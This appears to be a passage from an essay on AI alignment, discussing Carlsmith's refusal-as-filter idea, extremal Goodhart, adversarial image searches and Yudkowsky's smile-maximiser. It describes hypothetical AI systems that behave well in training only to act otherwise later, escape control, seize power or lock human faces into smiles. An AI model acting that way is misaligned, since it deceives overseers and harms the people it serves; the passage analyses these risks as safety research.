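Carlsmith expects that a refusal will work as a filter. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. This removes the pressure to push the concept of honesty to its extreme.

A threshold alone doesn't keep out degenerate inputs. When Nguyen and colleagues stopped their gradient searches at 99.99% confidence, most of the resulting images were still unrecognizable. The same threshold would be harmless if it were used only to sort photographs, so the outcome depends on where the inputs come from.

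Suppose one option in a million is disastrous, and the filter wrongly passes one in a thousand of those. If an AI considers 1,000 options, the chance that any disastrous one gets through is about one in a million. If it considers ten billion, about ten will get through, even though the filter is just as accurate. If disastrous options serve the AI's other goals best, it will almost always choose one of those ten.

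Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two main difficulties for his approach. The other is how much weight to give each refusal. A large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal that has too little weight, but if the refusal is absolute, the AI may focus on avoiding even the smallest chance of breaking it and stop being useful.

He also worries that an AI might behave well in training only so that it can do something else later. A commenter on his essay made the related point that an AI that only wants reward would work well as long as people could control it, so its good behaviour in new situations would be weak evidence about what it would do once it could escape.

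### How wide is the search?

Two scores can rank options the same way over a small range but differently over a larger one. Suppose an AI gives option x a score of 4x, while the option's true value is −(x − 5)². From 0 to 4, both rise with x, so the highest-scoring option is also the best. If the options run up to 100, the highest-scoring one has a true value of −9,025.

Carlsmith calls this effect "extremal Goodhart" and complains that nobody has rigorously worked out when it applies to values. The usual argument seems to predict that two people with slightly different values would consider each other's ideal worlds nearly worthless, which many would find hard to believe. He grants that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

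Image experiments are most useful here because they compare the same kind of score over narrow and wide sets of options. Keeping the best of 10,000 StyleGAN faces gives a very different result from following a gradient through all possible pictures. But these experiments can't show how wide an AI's options would be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it can do more. Carlsmith hopes that developers can raise an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to seize power, then test and train it at that level before giving it more freedom. This might work for AIs of intermediate ability, but an AI that already runs the solar system has about as wide a choice as physics allows.

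### Would a smarter mind make the same mistakes?

The image results only partly support Hibbard's view that a superintelligence would recognise smiles too well to be fooled. Some training methods made networks harder to fool, but greater accuracy alone did not.

Brains may have similar weaknesses. In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues evolved pictures to excite single neurons in monkeys, and some excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural pictures did. They looked like dreamlike mixtures of familiar shapes. But a single neuron's response is very different from a monkey's judgement of what it sees, and even more different from a considered human preference.

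Carlsmith points out that there are two ways to ask an AI for the most cat-like image. Prompting an image model for one produces a sensible cat, but using gradients to search for the image a network scores as most cat-like may produce something very different. He leans towards the second test, since people don't necessarily know which food would taste best to them either. The better test probably depends on how the AI plans. An AI that describes a good outcome and works towards it resembles the prompted model, while one that tries millions of plans against an internal score resembles the gradient search.

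Yudkowsky imagines that Hibbard's machine learns to agree with Hibbard about every possible human expression. It would behave well while pleasing people was the only way to get smiles. Once it had the technology, it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Those would be real smiles by the standard the machine had learned, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would not prevent this.
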